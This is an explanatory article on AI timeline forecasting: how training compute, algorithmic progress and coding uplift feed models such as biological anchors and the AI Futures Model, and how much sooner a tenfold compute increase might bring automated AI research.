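# Can a Large Compute Investment Bring Superintelligence Sooner? Computing Power, AGI Timelines and the Forecasts of Frontier Labs

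## What is being forecast, and what does computing power have to do with it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Most of the public argument is about two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The companies trying to build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, buy computing power ("compute") on a very large scale. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the resources going into AI and publishes many of the public figures on compute.

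### What training consumes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this across trillions of tokens for a recent model. Later stages use human ratings of the model's answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

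Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about the same for GPT-3 and 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, which is nearly 70 times as much.

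Larger budgets improve a model's predictions in a regular way. If C is training compute and L is the prediction error, then over a wide range

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. (Fuller versions add a term for the part of the text that no model could predict.) The exponent b is small. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration: ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another cut of 11% takes another factor of ten, so a hundred times the original compute. Equal gains need equal multiples, which is why people in the field count compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It also means that each step costs far more than the last. If the price of compute stays the same, moving from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one buys the same proportional improvement as moving from $1 billion to $10 billion.

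The formula covers only prediction error. It doesn't specify how low that error must be before a model can write working software or run a research project, so anyone who wants to forecast a date has to estimate that from other sources.

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. Much of the rest is algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that produce a better model from the same compute. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Suppose a lab trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another a year later with 5×10^25, and that by then better methods can match the old result with a third of the compute. The new model's effective compute is 5 × 3 = 15 times that of the old one,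 although the lab used only five times as much compute. The measure is convenient but rough, since some improvements help only with particular abilities or help less at larger scale.

### Where a lab's compute goes

A lab uses a small part of its compute for the final training run, which produces the released model. It uses much more for experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing research ideas, and for related work such as generating artificial training data or training models it never releases. Inference compute is used to run trained models, largely for customers.

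Using investor documents that journalists had seen, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final training run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour; the middle of those ranges comes to about $400 million. By these estimates, all the final runs together made up roughly a tenth of R&D compute spending.

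Data from one company in one year is weak evidence. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two Chinese labs that had disclosed their finances in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Their share of computing operations is probably larger than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, between runs and after failed jobs.

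The split of compute between research and serving customers also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about half to R&D and half to inference, while research took the larger share the year before. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock market listing. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third, by one estimate, went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

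"Ten times more compute" can therefore mean several things. A lab could put the whole increase into one training run, run ten times as many experiments, or serve more users. These amounts don't have to rise together. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while the company's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

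### How fast training compute has grown

The compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), according to Epoch AI. For the largest language models, the rate since mid-2020 was nearer 5, with a much wider interval (3.1 to 7.3), and the group recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary. Two more years of data have not changed the estimate much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Training compute rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or a little over fourfold a year. Labs seldom publish these numbers, so most of the recent figures are outside estimates.

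Labs increased training compute by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Most of the increase came from higher spending. The dashboard shows training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year, over a longer period starting in 2016.

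A lab that just keeps up with the trend will still get its tenfold increase. At 5 times a year, this takes log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. At 4 times a year, it takes 20 months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power, as distinct from what its largest training run uses, grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. That is a similar pace, equivalent to a tenfold increase in a little under 20 months.

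A tenfold increase in computing power is "sudden" only if it outpaces the existing trend of 4 to 5 times a year. A lab that grows tenfold in twelve months ends the year with 2 to 2.5 times as much computing power as the trend would have given it. It is doubtful that anyone can buy and power chips that quickly, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. It is harder to estimate how many months this lead would take off the wait for human-level AI, because algorithmic progress depends on researchers and experiments as well as on the size of the largest training run.

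### The milestones, in order

AGI is hard to date because the term is loosely defined. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave median dates of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The answers are 69 years apart, though the questions sound nearly alike. Forecasts can also refer to different kinds of event. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until a system with some capability exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

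The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): the point at which a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's exact test, the AI uses 5% of the lab's compute and is as productive as the human coders would be without any AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the point at which a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This takes coding ability plus "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
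- Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR): an AI whose lead over the lab's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.
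- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): the group's stricter version of superintelligence, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AC, SAR and SIAR concern only AI research, and the group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. Once AI reaches SAR and does the research, each improvement could help produce the next. If this happens through AI improving algorithms, without growth in hardware, it is called a software-only intelligence explosion. In the group's simulations, going from SAR to ASI sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more compute is available.

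AI assistance speeds up work well before any of these milestones. Forecasters use "uplift" to mean the factor by which it speeds up a worker or a team. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding uplift at AI companies as 2, and he expected AC to correspond to about 20. Doubling the speed of every programmer does not double the speed of progress, since researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

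### Two measures of progress

Forecasters need to measure how far current AI systems have progressed. The measure they use most is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

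ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The difference adds up quickly. Over one year a two-hour horizon grows to between six and seven hours at the historical rate, and to about thirteen at the 2025 rate.

The measure has known flaws. AI Futures Project notes that the people who set the human times on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that the curve fitting can lower a model's horizon after the model improves on some group of tasks. The larger problem is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would need to be a hundred years. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite,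 which a steady exponential trend would never reach.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that old and new models remain comparable after the easier tests no longer distinguish between them. Points on the scale have no everyday meaning, so the rate of change is what matters. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so compute growth alone does not explain the faster pace, and reasoning training contributed a good deal to it.

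### A median, a most likely year and a conditional forecast

A timeline is best given as a probability distribution, but headlines tend to quote a single number from it. This can mislead badly because these distributions have long tails on the late side. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. In a distribution of this shape, the most likely single year usually comes before the median, because the probability in the late tail is spread over decades.

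Confusion over this followed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the medians for AGI at the time as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* and the *Independent* compared the old most likely year with a third quantity, the date the new model gives in a single run with every input at its median value. That date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs. A like-for-like comparison shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

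Many forecasts are also conditional. The August 2026 forecasts assumed that labs go as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so the same forecaster can call SAR in 2027 likely under the condition but less likely than not overall.

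## How do forecasters turn computing power into a date?

Forecasters usually estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, then project how much the leading lab will have each year. The forecast date is the year when the lab's compute passes that threshold. The main models differ in how they estimate the threshold and in whether they include AI speeding up its own development before then.

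### Biological anchors

The best-known early model took its threshold from biology. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to date "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain and its evolution as reference points. Her central calculation is:

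training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of thought at human speed. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. The last term, K × P^α, is the number of pieces of feedback needed to train a model with P parameters, with α around 0.8.

Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 operations per second and added a factor of ten because artificial designs seemed less efficient, so F is 10^16. A neural network of that size would have about 3×10^14 parameters and would need about 10^13 pieces of feedback. Multiplying F by the number of pieces of feedback gives 10^29 FLOP for each second of horizon, though her distributions center nearer 10^30. At 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon, a one-minute horizon requires 6×10^31 FLOP and a one-year horizon requires 3×10^37. She called the horizon her biggest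 source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

She therefore split the brain-sized network into three cases, added three other anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide to the minimum compute required:

| Hypothesis | Source of the requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
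| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
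| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra also assigned zero probability to compute requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if that amount or slightly more were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model.

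The other half of the model projects how much compute developers could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a ceiling tied to the size of the largest national economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. The probability that someone can afford transformative AI in a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute affordable that year. This probability reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Two years later she moved her median to 2040.

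A tenfold increase in compute adds little to the probability of success when the estimated compute requirement spans many orders of magnitude. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the 14 orders of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP. Ten times more compute covers one more order of magnitude, which raises the probability of having enough by 1/14, or about 7 percentage points.

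If a threshold is 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 and effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, each factor of ten takes log 10 / log 3.6 = 1.8 years, and reaching the threshold takes 21.6 years. A lab that starts with ten times as much compute and grows at the same rate gets there 1.8 years sooner. An error in the growth rate matters far more because it applies to all 12 factors of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, reaching the threshold takes 11.7 years.

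Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He thought it could show which ranges of dates were reasonable, rather than pick out a year.

### What the review found

The growth rates in that example come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. He judged Cotra's date about twenty years too late and looked for the input responsible. He took his figures from John Crox, who had checked Cotra's assumptions against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

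Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year, and the actual figure was 3.0. Her figures imply growth in physical compute of about 2.8 times a year, compared with an actual 3.6. She was close on spending and on the price of compute, but she left out the trend toward longer training runs.

That assumption came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Her estimate would have been much too low even without this adjustment, since halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only 1.7 times a year. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task, because researchers had already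 found most of the easy efficiency gains in image classification, while the most advanced language models still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

The biological anchors, which drew most of the criticism at the time, had much less effect on the estimate. Alexander reports that it barely changes if only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days is kept, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

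The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research had traced this to its use of single fixed values instead of distributions for inputs such as algorithmic progress. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives AGI in 2030. This is encouraging for the method but doesn't confirm it, because 2030 is being compared with other people's forecasts and the threshold remains untested.

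### Feedback from partial automation

Tom Davidson published that later version, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to AI research until the threshold is reached. Davidson divided AI software and hardware R&D into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In between, AI does a growing share of the work, so algorithms improve faster and the next tasks can be automated sooner.

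In a simplified calculation, if AI does 20% of the tasks in negligible time, people can put all their hours into the remaining 80% and finish 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much. At 50% the factor is 2, and at 90% it is 10, so the acceleration starts slight and becomes large as AI gets close to doing all the tasks. However, each further improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last, which works against this acceleration.

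Alexander says that adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the original result with Davidson's settings and puts the updated result in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs.

Davidson kept the brain-based threshold, while Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* based the requirement on how hard it is to tell a model's text from human writing. One input is how slowly trained judges would make that distinction. Epoch AI had no reliable data for this, so it polled its own staff and chose a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. It described the resulting requirement as a soft upper bound.

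### The AI Futures Model

By 2025 there was a more direct source of evidence, the measured performance of AI on long tasks. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, used it in place of the brain. The model simulates a leading lab through a loop:

1. The lab's compute grows along a projected path. Fixed shares of it go to training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives the effective compute of the best model.
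3. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.
4. Human coders, AI coders and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the lab completes.
5. The number of experiments, multiplied by the quality of the lab's research taste, gives its research effort. This raises software efficiency, and the loop returns to step 2.

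Extra compute helps by training a larger model, running more experiments and running more AI coders, but each of these has diminishing returns. With the default settings, ten times as much coding labor counts as only about three times as much, because people and programs working in parallel interfere with each other. Coding labor also can't fully replace experiment compute.

The simulation uses the same formulas for all three of its stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the lab. In the third, AI does the research alone, and the model simulates its self-improvement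 toward superintelligence.

Forecasters enter a distribution for each input, and the program runs the simulation many times with values drawn at random from those distributions. AI Futures Project says that only some inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Forecasters also use their judgment to adjust the output. In December, Lifland moved his median for AC from the model's late 2030 to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

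### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

To give a date for an Automated Coder (AC), the loop needs an estimate of the effective compute AC requires. The December version based this estimate on METR's time horizon. The program converts the historical trend from calendar time to effective compute, extends it to the horizon the forecaster thinks an AC would have, and uses the compute at that point as the requirement.

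The date depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, AC requires a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), and each doubling takes four months. The horizon has to double 11 times, which takes 44 months. If AC requires a hundred working years, it takes 70 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year after 27 months and a hundred working years after 34, and it becomes infinite at 40 months.

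Forecasters disagree about the shape of the trend, and a few years of data aren't enough to settle the question. Kokotajlo favors an accelerating trend because he expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length. In December, switching to a steady exponential made his AC date five years later, moving it to 2034.

Lifland and colleagues added two other anchors in August 2026. The one they prefer is coding uplift. They track uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all, and assume that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

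number of doublings = log 19 / log 2 = 4.25

time = 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

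All of these alternatives appear in the authors' discussion of the evidence. The low value for current uplift is the top of the 1.04 to 1.2 range from a METR study. METR thought this range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high value is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The required uplift of 32 comes from the full model's median case, but the authors think the real figure is somewhat lower.

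The doubling time has the weakest support. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Exaggerating the gain by a constant factor would not affect the doubling time, but if the exaggeration grew between surveys, the doubling time would look too short. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

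The third anchor is revenue. The model relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and extends the relationship to a guess at what such a company would earn when it reached AC. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Because the model links revenue to capability instead of the calendar, a slowdown in data center construction also slows the revenue forecast. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers, and no revenue figure obviously corresponds to automated coding.

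Lifland and colleagues found it surprising and somewhat encouraging that the three anchors gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned toward their existing views.

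### Which inputs drive the date

An outside check came from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. He objected that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters and that one of them, which sets whether successive time horizon doublings get easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. His replacement has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons:

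dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The left side is the rate at which software improves. Dividing L by 1 − f gives the speedup from the earlier example, in which people concentrate on the tasks AI can't yet do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and a higher β means improvements get harder to find more quickly. As effective compute, C × S, increases, f rises along an S-shaped curve.

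Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6 times a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. He deliberately made the model conservative in some respects by assuming that AI never automates all of the work and that research taste is not a separate skill.

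β and the extra effective compute needed to automate more tasks moved the date much more than the other inputs. In Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much at the favorable end and 240 million times as much at the unfavorable end. Measured in orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase in compute covers about a third of the increase needed to reach 99% at the favorable end, but only about an eighth at the unfavorable end.

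The relative weight of labor and compute made little difference to Kwa's dates because both grow quickly in his projections. He concluded that the AI Futures Model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. This gives some support to the model's structure but less to its inputs, since Kwa took many of his own inputs from other timelines models and from asking around.

### How the medians moved

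The AI Futures Project's revisions also show that correcting a model can move the date more than new evidence about AI does. The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, put its superhuman coder milestone, which is slightly stronger than AC, in January 2027. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller boost from AI assistance before full automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated the boost. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about one year, including experiment compute added another, and changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons, accounted for the remaining year.

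In 2026 the medians for AC moved back toward the present:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The April change came mostly from faster progress in coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone moves AC about six months earlier.

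Kokotajlo's August median is half a year earlier than May 2028, the date from the three-input calculation. In the full model, uplift accelerates as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and faster research feeds back into better models. The authors still disagree a great deal about how late AC could arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, while Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050.

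Between December and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecasts about two years earlier, even though the group had not updated its compute projections. The shift therefore came from reassessing how capable AI already was, how quickly it was improving, and how much further it had to go. Halstead noted that he now expected more spending on data centers than the projections assumed.

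### Can one number stand for compute?

In all these models, a single quantity, effective compute, determines how capable an AI is. This was a reasonable simplification when labs put nearly all their training compute into predicting text. Labs now also use large amounts for reinforcement learning and for letting a model reason longer before it answers, and the same amount of compute can have quite different effects depending on how they use it. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, is an example.

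Software efficiency is the reduction in compute needed to reach the same capability, so any estimate of it also depends on how capability is measured. Two benchmarks can give different figures for the same improvement in algorithms.

The AI Futures Project raised both points itself in August, calling the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". It therefore switched the model's main display to ECI. It set the current level at 161 and the current rate of progress at 15 points a year, and assumed that every tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points.

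The change gives forecasters a measure they can check against published scores. But the underlying assumption is the same, because ECI is also a single number and the model relates it to effective compute with a straight line. In the model, a lab that uses ten times more compute for reinforcement learning gets the same gain as one that uses ten times more for pretraining.

The uplift anchor makes the problem less serious for forecasts that continue existing trends, because the current uplift and its growth rate already reflect whatever mix of methods the labs are using. It helps less if compute alone suddenly departs from its trend, because the forecaster then needs to know how much of the recent progress came from compute.

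## How much sooner would ten times more compute bring human-level AI?

Recent AI progress has come from a combination of more compute, better algorithms and new kinds of training. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to isolate the part that depends on compute. They estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI, but their formulas can also be used to estimate how much extra compute would speed it up. With their parameters, a lab whose training compute stayed ten times above its trend would reach a given time horizon about 10 months sooner. If the lab also had ten times more experiment compute and its algorithms improved accordingly, the gain would approach 21 months. A lab that only bought its chips ahead of schedule would gain less, and almost nothing on milestones more than two years away.

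### How compute growth turns into horizon growth

The model starts from two equations. The first relates ability to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and β has the same role as in Kwa's model. Unlike Kwa, Whitfill and colleagues leave out human researchers.

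Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles where the top and bottom of that fraction rise equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the rate of increase of the logarithm, so halving it turns fourfold growth a year into twofold growth. Combining the two equations gives:

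growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

The elasticity ε is roughly the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiment compute are fixed shares of a lab's R&D compute, they grow at the same rate, g, and the result is:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

METR's time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at fairly steady rates up to 2025. If λ/β is constant, ε must have been constant too, so F is a power law, with the horizon proportional to effective compute raised to the power ε. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's growth rate, so if compute growth falls by half, a 7-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

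This result depends on several assumptions:

- Effective training compute alone determines the time horizon, however the lab divides it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.
- Experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, since adding AI researchers would have no effect.
- Algorithms adjust quickly when compute growth changes. The authors put the half-life of the adjustment at some months and ignore the time it takes to train and release a model.
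- Training and experiment compute keep the same shares of R&D compute.
- The relationship seen up to 2025 continues to hold.

Whitfill and colleagues relaxed the second assumption in an appendix by adding human researchers. They used earlier estimates for OpenAI, which gave labor about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third, and assumed that staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. They found that halving compute growth would then cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute has been growing so much faster than staff.

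Separating A from C is also a simplification, because it treats a better algorithm as the same multiplier at every scale. The most important advances may instead depend on scale. Epoch AI has tested this by adding them to a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and measuring how much compute they save. If an advance helps mainly in large models, a lab can't count its benefit separately from the compute needed to use it.

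### A test on Llama and Qwen models

If F is a power law, models with the same algorithms but different compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers each trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way. They had the Llama models tested directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually tests models, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores.

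This gave 30 data points. The regression gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all of them. Training compute explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (a partial R² of 0.906). A partial R² of 1 would require every combination to follow a straight line with the same slope.

The points leveled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had less data for its size than the smaller ones. To correct for this, the authors calculated the least compute that would have achieved each model's prediction error with the best balance of size and data. This improved the fit to 0.949. Their later calculations use an elasticity of about 0.454.

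The line holds reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But there are only two families, and some of the flattening remained after the correction, so the authors didn't consider the evidence decisive. Both families also date from 2024, before training for long reasoning became standard, and the elasticity could differ for reasoning models.

The elasticity also gives an estimate of how quickly algorithms had been improving. Subtracting the growth in training compute leaves about 3.5 times a year, close to the 3.0 in the review of Cotra's model. The 95% interval is very wide, from about 2 to 37 times a year, and is a better guide to the precision of these parameters than the high R².

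### What a tenfold increase is worth

The tenfold case is a calculation from these parameters, not a forecast that the authors made. With algorithms fixed, ten times more training compute multiplies the time horizon by:

10^0.454 = 2.8

That is 1.5 doublings. METR (2026) reports that its original data showed the horizon doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 1.5 doublings take about 10.5 months, so the lab would reach any given horizon that much sooner. At a doubling time of 4 months, closer to the recent rate, the gain is 6 months.

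If experiment compute also rises tenfold, algorithms eventually improve more than they otherwise would have. The parameters for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, so the long-run factor is:

10^(0.454 × 1.95) = 7.7

This is 2.9 doublings, or about 21 months of progress at the slower rate and 12 months at the faster one. The estimate assumes that a shortage of researchers doesn't slow the lab down. In the version that gives labor two-thirds of the weight, if the lab adds no staff, experiment compute counts for only a third as much and the factor falls to 3.9.

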